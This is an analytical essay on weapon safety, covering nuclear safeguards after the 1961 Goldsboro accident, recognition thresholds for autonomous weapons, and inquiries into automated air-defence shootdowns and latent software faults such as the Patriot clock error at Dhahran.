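On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The break-up tugged on one bomb much as a deliberate drop would have, so lanyards pulled out its safing pins, its parachute opened and its arming sequence began. It landed almost intact. The other bomb fell without a working parachute and broke apart. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also wrecked the switch's contacts, so it was not close to exploding.

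Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), he found that the bomb had four safety mechanisms, one of which did nothing in the air, and that the aircraft's break-up had defeated two more. This left what he called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". Robert McNamara, defence secretary when the accident happened, later said there was no nuclear explosion only because two wires did not cross.

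The last switch was set to "safe" and worked, so the escape was less a matter of luck than McNamara's version suggests. But Jones also reported that aircraft had carried bombs with this switch wrongly enabled, because of shorted wires or human error. If the switch had been enabled on the intact bomb at Goldsboro, nothing else on Jones's list would have prevented a detonation.

The older devices failed together because they responded to signs of intended use, and an accident could produce the same signs. Jones called the devices "not complex enough" and wanted safeguards that responded to signs an accident was less likely to produce. This is consistent with Perrow, who blames complexity for accidents, because designers can provide such safeguards without adding many parts that affect one another.

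### The limits of 1968 and the devices that followed

An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Later estimates used different definitions, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

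In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set clearer limits on the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon received its pre-arming signal. The limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire. He also required that the chance of a nuclear yield be less than one in a million if the conventional explosives went off at a single point.

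Weaver quotes the text of the two main limits, while the National Security Archive describes the standard as an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, in both normal and abnormal conditions. The two versions can agree for normal conditions, because ten thousand weapons, each with a one-in-a-billion risk over a ten-year life, have a combined risk of one in 100,000 per decade, or one in a million per year. They agree for accidents only if about one weapon a year is involved in an accident, and the Thule crash alone involved four.

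Sandia's engineers could not show that existing weapons met these limits, since there had been too few accidents to calculate such small probabilities. They burned and damaged components to see what would happen. Circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers then developed a new design built around two main devices:

- A strong link is a mechanical switch in a barrier around the parts needed for detonation. It lets arming signals through only after receiving a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently in the safe position.
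- A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in an accident. In a fire, for example, a material inside it melts well before the barrier or the strong link gives way, so the weapon is already dead when its protection fails.

Engineers reach the very small probabilities by multiplying the failure rates of separate safety subsystems. If two subsystems each fail once in a thousand accidents, and they fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. A third brings the figure to one in a billion. Weaver warns that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs. Nobody could observe enough accidents to confirm the limits, so they depend on an argument about how the parts fail, supported by tests and computer models.

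Strong and weak links do little to stop a person who has the equipment to arm the weapon properly. Coded locks, known as permissive action links, deal with that risk by blocking the arming circuit until someone enters a code. However, the code might not reach a crew that has a genuine order, especially after an attack has damaged communications.

### Why the services resisted

Each of these safeguards made it slightly more likely that a weapon would fail when ordered to fire. Removable cores took time to insert. A garbled but genuine signal could lock a strong link permanently, and a weak link could disable a weapon that had been through a fire even if its commander still needed it. In the late 1950s, Sandia engineers proposed a switch for missile warheads that would close only when it sensed the conditions of flight. The Army objected that an extra part would make the warheads less reliable.

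The Army was right in principle. If the switch worked 999 times in 1,000, about one warhead in a force of 1,000 would fail because of it. That loss is small compared with the benefit of removing a substantial risk of accidental explosion, but commanders could see the loss much more easily than the benefit. Reviewing Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, Sagan describes senior Air Force officials opposing Sandia's devices because they feared a loss of readiness.

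Concerns about cost and confidence in the existing weapons also delayed safety improvements. In the mid-1970s Sandia identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, but the Defense Department did not accept its recommendations until 1979, and then only in principle. In 1990 only half the stockpile had the new safety design. The department has described its goal as "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so how safe the weapons must be depends on whoever decides what those requirements are.

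This history gives both schools some support. The engineers learned from accidents and greatly improved the weapons, as high-reliability theory would predict. But they took two decades to equip half the stockpile with the improvements, even though their organisation had plenty of money and strong reasons to care about safety.

### When recognition is the authorisation

A nuclear weapon needs outside authorisation to fire. A person who launches an autonomous weapon authorises an attack in general, but the machine's own recognition of a target serves as the authorisation to strike it.

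In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) treat the always/never dilemma as the nuclear version of a wider military problem: armed forces competing with an enemy have to balance safety against effectiveness. They apply Feaver's term to nuclear operations, as Scharre does in his interview. Extending it to tactical autonomous weapons is an inference from their general point.

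The strong link's designers could choose a pattern unlike anything in a crash or a fire. An autonomous weapon must respond to the appearance of an enemy radar or tank, which its designers cannot choose and which some harmless objects resemble. They therefore face a version of the Goldsboro problem that they cannot solve by picking a better signal.

Governments have begun to insist that people continue to authorise nuclear launches. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi as evidence of a growing consensus on this. Keeping a person in charge of each tactical attack is harder, because the weapon may need a radio link that the enemy can jam.

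Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when its communications link fails. If it stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link, but if it continues, nobody can correct it. Scharre lists jammed communications among the reasons a military might want full autonomy, and some drones in Ukraine already operate without a data link. A designer could compromise by letting the weapon attack only targets that a person had approved before the link failed, or only within a small area for a few minutes. These limits reduce the possible damage, but the weapon will miss targets that appear later or elsewhere.

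### Setting the threshold

Recognition software commonly scores each object on how closely it resembles a target, and designers choose the score above which the weapon may attack. Suppose a weapon examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. At the chosen threshold, it classifies 95 per cent of the hostile objects and 1 per cent of the harmless ones as targets. On average, that is 9.5 hostile objects and about 100 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten of the objects it classifies as targets will be hostile, even though both percentages sound good, because harmless objects outnumber hostile ones by 999 to one.

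A stricter threshold reduces wrong identifications but increases missed targets. The table shows this effect, assuming that the scores of hostile and harmless objects follow two bell curves of equal width. All figures are hypothetical averages.

| Harmless objects wrongly identified | Hostile objects found, out of 10 | Wrong identifications | Identifications that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
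| 0.1% | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 1 | 86% |
| 0.001% | 3.8 | 0.1 | 97% |

The first tightening is a good trade-off, since it prevents about 65 wrong identifications for each additional target missed. The second prevents about four, and the third fewer than one. How far to tighten depends on how much harm a missed target would do. Missing a radar may lead to the loss of an aircraft, while a missed missile may sink the ship the weapon was defending.

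The proportion of hostile objects matters as much as the threshold. If half of the 10,000 objects were hostile, the original setting would give 4,750 correct identifications and 50 wrong ones. This is another reason the Harpy is riskier than the HARM. The HARM's operator has already picked out a likely radar, whereas the Harpy may pass many harmless objects during its search.

Designers can also improve both sides of the trade-off. Scharre thinks AI, used well, could do this for nuclear operations by making weapons more dependable when needed and safer. In the example, suppose a second sensor performed as well as the first at its original setting, the two made errors independently, and the weapon attacked only when both agreed. The weapon would then find about nine of the ten targets and make only one wrong identification, whereas the single sensor finds six at the same error rate. The nuclear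 safety subsystems rely on the same arithmetic, which fails in the same way here if one decoy or software fault misleads both sensors.

A stricter threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to get low confidence scores. Scharre describes an experiment that used pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Image-recognition software identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. That experiment is more than a decade old, but GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) still lists poor handling of uncertainty among the problems to expect in weapons that use AI.

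### How far the comparison holds

Governments hope never to order a nuclear weapon to fire, and one that fired without an order could destroy a city. Tactical weapons fire often in a war, and each error usually does much less harm. Armies already accept that human gunners miss some targets and hit some wrong ones, so they can look for a tolerable rate of each error. If they applied Walske's one-in-a-million limit to every harmless object in the example, the weapon would find only about two of the ten targets. The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons calls for minimising failures but sets no comparable number. Frequent use also lets armies count and correct errors, whereas nuclear designers have had few to study.

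The dilemma comes closer to its nuclear form in a crisis. Scharre suggests that a government might send armed autonomous drones to patrol a disputed area when tension is high. One might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it when nobody wanted to start a war. A stricter threshold would not prevent this, because the identification was correct. He told 80,000 Hours that a commander can order people to defend themselves without starting a war and trust them to work out what that means. He is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences the same way.

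In such a crisis the drones should attack almost nothing, but if war begins their commanders will want them to attack at once. The commanders could prepare separate rules for each situation, but they would still need to tell every drone which rules to follow, and an enemy starting a war would probably jam the radio links first.

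## Investigations of shootdowns by automated air defences

Air defences have used automatic engagement modes for longer than other weapons, because an incoming missile may leave people too little time to identify it and decide what to do. Their crews have decades of experience with the trade-off between failing to engage real threats and firing on the wrong targets. Three fatal mistakes, one in 1988 and two in 2003, led to official inquiries into what the equipment displayed and how people responded.

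### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and can automate much of the work from tracking to firing. But Captain Will Rogers, not Aegis, decided to fire at the aircraft, and he turned the key himself.

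The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The aircraft flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. Crist noted that only seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rogers, the ship's captain, knew of the aircraft for about four of those minutes and spent most of them dealing with the gunboats and a faulty gun.

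Two pieces of wrong information made the airliner look like an attacking F-14 fighter. One came from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft electronically and marks it friendly if it gives the right coded reply. Flight 655 replied with a civilian code, as airliners do, but early in the flight an operator's console briefly showed a military code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator had aimed his query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the query would not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. Crist thought the military code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions could carry signals unusually far, but nobody could verify this.

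The other error concerned altitude. Twenty to thirty seconds before Rogers decided to fire, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Three others later supported him. The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles struck it at 13,500 feet. The operators' consoles gave the correct altitude as a number, but the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show live altitude.

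The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), traced part of this problem to the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued that the system should display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without this display, operators had to calculate the rate themselves during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times. Jaffe's managers rejected the idea, and he conceded that some of their reasons were good. Display space was limited, operators already had a great deal to read, and the shape of the radar beam could have made the figure unreliable. In 1988 Crowe found that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

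Nobody has fully explained the false reports of a descent. Crist favoured "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject information that doesn't fit. Ding describes another possibility, based on a naval officer's later reconstruction. Aegis gives each radar contact a track number. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, while a nearby American ship, USS Sides, entered it as 4131. Aegis may have automatically kept only 4131. By the time the crew asked about 4474, the system had given that number to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

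Confusion over the airliner's track number would explain why several people agreed that it was descending when their own instruments contradicted this. However, in Fogarty's timeline, the airliner received the number 4131 within seconds of its detection, about six minutes before the reports of a descent. If that timing is right, some of the crew must have kept using the old number for most of the flight. A simpler possibility is that an operator read the shrinking distance to the aircraft as its altitude.

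General Crist and Admiral Crowe also disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

### The Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley worked on Patriot as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in lower, more crowded airspace, where it was much more likely to misidentify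 an object.

Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in 1991, when Patriot crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble, but his warning had no effect. The Army then cut crew training and required less experience of its crews.

On 23 March 2003 (24 March according to Scharre), early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have exposed the mistake but failed to identify the Tornado as friendly. According to Scharre, the battery needed an operator's approval to fire, and the operator accepted the software's classification. A British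 inquiry quoted by Ding found that the Patriot crew had "about one minute" to decide whether to fire.

Researchers call the operator's mistake automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it enough. An internal Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". A general who asked for Hawley's help described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks the job encourages automation bias, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and taking over at once when it is wrong.

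On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile and destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt. By then, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators blamed electromagnetic interference. Ding cites an explanation that Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft produced "ghost tracks". The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed the pilot of a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Its seeker had probably searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing, and picked up the aircraft instead.

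The standby rule did not cause this accident, because the system could have fired at the false track without any order if the launchers had been ready all along. But the rule gave less protection than it seemed to, since the officer could cancel it with an order that sounded like a precaution. Afterwards the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again in that campaign.

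### How often the Patriot was wrong

Hawley and Scharre count two wrongful shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, while Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12, or 25 per cent. Ding includes the F-16 encounter, which apparently adds one to both the incidents and the engagements. Two in 11 is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, because only the pilot fired in the F-16 encounter. But with so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying error rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, even assuming the engagements were independent.

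The rate is much lower when measured against the number of chances to make a mistake. Sixty batteries took part in the invasion, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. Scharre quotes a 2005 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". On that basis, Patriot shot down fewer than two friendly aircraft per million observations.

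These figures are compatible because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. A commander deciding whether to trust a particular warning would have needed the figure per engagement, but nobody could have estimated it accurately before the war without knowing how many missiles Iraq would fire.

### Three explanations for each case

Ding thinks both older theories start too late because they concentrate on what happens once a weapon is in service. He blames the way the Pentagon buys software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it try it out near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Operators may therefore receive confusing displays, discover dangers that earlier trials would have exposed, or report faults that nobody is willing to pay to correct. Hawley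 told Ding that an insect could change the settings on an early Patriot interface by landing on a control, but the Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money.

| Case | Normal accident | Failed organisation | Users consulted too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A stray IFF reply, and perhaps a changed track number, misled a crew with minutes to act | Officers passed on reports without checking them | Aegis had no display of climb or descent |
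| Tornado | Wrong classification, failed IFF and a trusting operator coincided | The Army taught inexperienced crews to trust the system | Exercises had exposed the IFF fault, but it remained |
| F/A-18 | A false track and an order to prepare combined to produce a launch | The officer in charge did not know or forgot which mode the batteries were in | Automatic mode gave operators few points at which to intervene |

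Ding grants that the F/A-18 case fits normal accident theory best. Interference, a launcher setting, a firing mode and a missile's seeker combined in a way the crew did not expect, and they had almost no time to intervene. Hawley calls both Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, yet one of the Army's investigators told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley's explanation is that specialists can predict the kinds of error automation will cause, but not how many or when. The exact sequence on 2 April still seems to have surprised everyone, which is enough to meet Perrow's definition.

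The Tornado case fits that definition much less well. The task force reported that Patriot's IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a robust fix. Testers had also found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not correct the fault or teach operators about it. Ding therefore argues that the faults were known and fixable.

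The Army's own exercises are strong evidence that the accident was foreseeable, but they don't settle whether the purchasing process or the Army was to blame. High-reliability theorists would say that an army that ignores its own exercises has failed to learn. Ding replies that even experienced operators could have done little in one minute with faulty information. He is probably right about the operators, but the Army had years to act on the exercise results.

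The Vincennes case is the most mixed, because it involved both a hidden interaction of the kind Perrow describes, the stray IFF reply, and failures in the ship's organisation. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a different post and replaced him with someone who had only on-the-job training. Crist thought this had removed a check on the information reaching the captain. The experienced officer then accepted the reports of a descent without checking the altitude on his own console. Another officer had suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody followed this up.

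Standing orders also mattered. After an Iraqi attack on USS Stark in 1987, new rules of engagement stressed that American commanders need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Local instructions classed all aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe thought the Vincennes crew would probably have acted the same way even if it had never misidentified the airliner as an F-14. In terms of the always/never dilemma, the commanders had accepted more mistaken engagements to avoid missing a real attack, a choice they could have made with any weapon, however simple or well designed.

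### How far Ding's evidence goes

Ding made his test fairly difficult by choosing accidents that other writers had already explained with the older theories. Some of his evidence also predates the disasters. In March 1988, four months before the shootdown, Congress's auditors finished their interviews for a critical report on Aegis testing. They found that crews at the test ranges could work out roughly when and from which direction a simulated attack would come. Jaffe's account is weaker evidence because he gave it to Ding in a 2023 interview, with the disaster in mind and nearly fifty years after he argued with his managers.

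The larger problem is that Ding does not compare accident rates between similar systems that contractors built in different ways, which he would need to do to show that the waterfall process raises the risk. Three of his four American cases were accidents: the two described here and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. He says that American military software typically came from the waterfall process, so that process must also have produced many systems that never had a serious accident.

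Ding presents his fourth case, the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, as a contrast. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its development unit, which worked closely with users. The number of flights overloaded the program, and engineers fixed it within 12 hours. The airlift evacuated more than 120,000 people. This is a good argument for being able to repair software quickly, but Ding acknowledges that it was a single mission and that a failure would have had different consequences. For example, an aircraft might have taken off without arrangements for refuelling. The program also did not have to identify targets, and its users could tell that it had stopped working, whereas the Patriot operators had no such warning on 23 March.

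Ding's theory is most useful for explaining what happens before the other two theories apply. He accepts that bad development can produce the complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow worries about, and can leave operators unable to work as a high-reliability organisation would. Early trials with users are more important for autonomous weapons, because operators have even less chance to make up for a poor design when a weapon fires without approval. But such trials might not have revealed the ghost tracks, since operators can report only problems that they have met or can imagine, and the trials might never have put the radars close enough together to produce them.

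### The American fighters lost over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake during an Iranian attack, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service figures also attributed the losses to friendly fire.

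It is less certain who fired. Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion* describes early suspicion of a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources instead said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had mistaken the aircraft for enemies and fired three missiles. The tail damage and the survival of all six people fit small air-to-air missiles better than Patriot's larger ones. Infostart's *Iráni háború* (2026) noted in early March that officials had not confirmed the F/A-18 account. If it is correct, a pilot misidentified the aircraft, and the incident should not count against automated air defences.

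The December 2024 shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 by the cruiser USS Gettysburg is better documented. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### What investigators miss

After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. He doubted the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit a friendly aircraft, and pointed out that they had done what the Army trained them to do.

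Investigators of the Vincennes were more lenient. Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed at the time and found that he had no other responsible choice. The Department of Defense also withdrew a censure of one officer. This was fairer to the crew, but Crowe also cleared Aegis and held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He put his suggestions about the displays at the end, as possible improvements.

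Inquiries also tend to look no further than the crew. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page official report and none to RCA. He attributes such gaps partly to the boards usually being made up of military operators, who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials. Reprimands and extra training are also quicker than redesigning a weapon. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the Patriot shootdowns. A year later Hawley reported that tests of new Patriot software still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script.

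Witnesses can be wrong even about events minutes earlier. After the shootdown, the crew of the Vincennes reported that the aircraft had been descending. Fogarty could correct this only because the Aegis system had recorded the aircraft's altitude and the operators' actions second by second.

As Perrow complained, investigators seldom study cases in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can say whether automation has made mistaken shootdowns more or less common. Crowe, for example, wrote only one sentence about an encounter the day before the Vincennes fired, when another American ship, USS Halsey, warned off an Iranian F-14.

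## Software faults that lay hidden in fielded weapons

A latent fault is a defect in a fielded system that has no effect until particular conditions arise. Unlike metal parts, program code doesn't wear out, so when software fails after years of good service, it is usually because people have begun to use it in a new way.

Engineers check a program against its specification, which sets out what the program must do and in what conditions. If the specified conditions are wrong, the program can pass every check and still be dangerous. *Machine Failing* points out that engineers typically define a software failure as code that does not meet its requirements, which excludes such cases. It also cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that mattered for safety came at the concept stage.

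### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and no Patriot fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the computer in the battery guarding the air base had miscalculated the time.

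When a Patriot radar detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited area around that position. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and keeps tracking it.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which are exact. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert the count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. Binary represents fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and in this form one tenth is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and so on without end, just as one third never ends in decimals. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so the computer had to cut the series short.

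GAO does not print the stored value, but its error figures match a tenth cut off after 23 binary places. That number is about 0.0999999046, which is too small by roughly 0.0000000954. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so after *h* hours the calculated time was behind by

36,000 × *h* × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.00343 × *h* seconds.

Multiplying this by the missile's speed gives the distance between the centre of the range gate and the target.

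| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere. The shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres at the lower speed. The difference hardly matters, because Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

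The prediction depends on the time between two moments. If the computer had converted both using the same slightly short value for a tenth of a second, subtracting one from the other would have removed almost all of the third-of-a-second error. For the gate to drift as it did, the program must have compared the short time with one that did not contain the same error. GAO does not explain how this mismatch arose.

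The fault had been harmless in the conditions the designers assumed. They built Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour, and expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. After four hours, the gate would have been about 9 metres off for a target at that speed. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place for days and faced missiles two and a half times as fast. The shift is proportional to both running time and target speed, so the effects of the two changes multiplied.

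Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against portable ones because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The explanation for the battery's failure to fire at the Scud is therefore a reconstruction, though a strong one, since GAO checked it against the program's machine instructions. A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might still have missed.

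### The warning two weeks earlier

Israeli crews did use recorders. On 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software. The data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so the office could have calculated that it would reach 50 per cent after twenty hours. According to GAO, the officials never used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

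The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. The crews at Dhahran could have prevented the problem by restarting every few hours if anyone had told them to.

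The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, and Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on Army documents, reported that the software tape had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right, in which case the last two days of the delay occurred inside Saudi Arabia.

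### Steering on the USS John S. McCain

Software can also do all its calculations correctly and still mislead its users. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait, with one sailor, the helmsman, controlling both the steering and the propellers. The captain ordered a second sailor to take a neighbouring console, the lee helm, and the crew began transferring control of the propellers to it. According to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, someone accidentally transferred control of the steering as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it was working at the other console.

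The ship was using a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of control. Soule, who has reviewed the investigation, notes that the ship usually ran in this mode, and that both sailors who might have transferred steering control said they had been trying to transfer only control of the propellers.

The lee helmsman then tried to slow the ship, but the two throttles were not linked, so he slowed only the port propeller. This made the ship turn faster to port, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern also briefly turned the rudder to port. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's crew and injured 48.

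Nothing in the steering or propulsion had broken, according to the agency's findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted. One press of an emergency button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles. Investigators found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, but they mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight of training and procedures. gCaptain reports that the system had run for years without a major incident because sailors had found ways to cope with it. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls, according to Professional Mariner.

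### Unrecorded resets in the F-35

The F-35 fighter currently has software trouble with no single known cause and no accident linked to it. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The chapter *F-35 Lightning II* in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns that the aircraft's mission systems can become unstable, so the pilot may have to reset them in flight. In combat this "could have severe consequences".

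Nobody knows how often the resets happen. The maintenance database cannot log them automatically, and pilots tend not to mention them after landing, so the aircraft's reliability figures make the software look more stable than it is. In its reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024, DOT&E recommended recording the resets automatically, and it has now repeated that recommendation.

The next software version for most of the fleet was still in testing when the 2025 fiscal year ended. The developers had planned three iterations and needed at least thirteen. During the year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E saw this as a sign that developers had not done enough regression testing, which checks whether a change to one part of the software has broken another.

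### Which of these were normal accidents

In Perrow's terms, Dhahran was a component failure, not a normal accident. One fault led to the loss through a sequence that the project office could have calculated from data it already had. Even if the Scud had struck on 10 February, before the Israeli data arrived, the cause would have been hidden, but there would still have been no unexpected combination of failures.

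Ding also denies that Dhahran was a normal accident, but he argues in *Machine Failing* that a better Army culture and structure could not have prevented it either. He blames the distance between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers, in keeping with his theory that weapons become dangerous when developers consult users too late. His argument explains why the truncated value of one-tenth stayed in the program, but not the Army's conduct in the last two weeks before the accident. By then the Army had measured the fault and had a remedy that took about a minute, yet it warned its crews without giving a figure. High-reliability theorists would call this a plain failure to act on a weak signal.

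The McCain collision is closer to Perrow's definition. The transferred steering, the unlinked throttles and the rudder order from the stern were each manageable, but together they turned the ship faster than the crew could understand what was happening. However, the designers had foreseen the first step, since the normal mode had a safeguard against it, and the emergency button gave the crew a way to recover. It is a borderline case because a bad interface caused much of what Perrow attributes to complexity.

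The F-35's software shows signs of interactive complexity, because changes seem to have disturbed functions that already worked. Coupling was loose during testing, since testers had time to find the defects before release. It is much tighter for a pilot who must restart the mission systems during a fight. Of the software failures described so far, NORAD's false attack warning of November 1979 fits Perrow's theory best, because test software reached a live display in a way that nobody could later reproduce.

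### How hidden faults come to light

Israeli crews' records of how their systems performed revealed the Patriot's clock fault before the attack. Keeping such records is the easiest way to find a latent fault, but someone has to measure performance while everything still seems to work. The American crews had no such measurements, and engineers are just as uninformed when F-35 pilots reset their systems without reporting it.

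Engineers can also find a fault by reading the code and asking what would happen outside the specified conditions. The Dhahran calculation takes a few lines, but someone must first think of running the system for 100 hours. Tests reveal faults only in conditions the testers thought to include. After the war, the project office ran an endurance test to see whether long runs caused other problems.

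A fault may stay hidden until ordinary use creates the conditions that trigger it, as when F-22 fighters lost their navigation while crossing the International Date Line in 2007. Such a failure may alert engineers to the fault without killing anyone. At Dhahran, a warning came before the deaths but did not prevent them.

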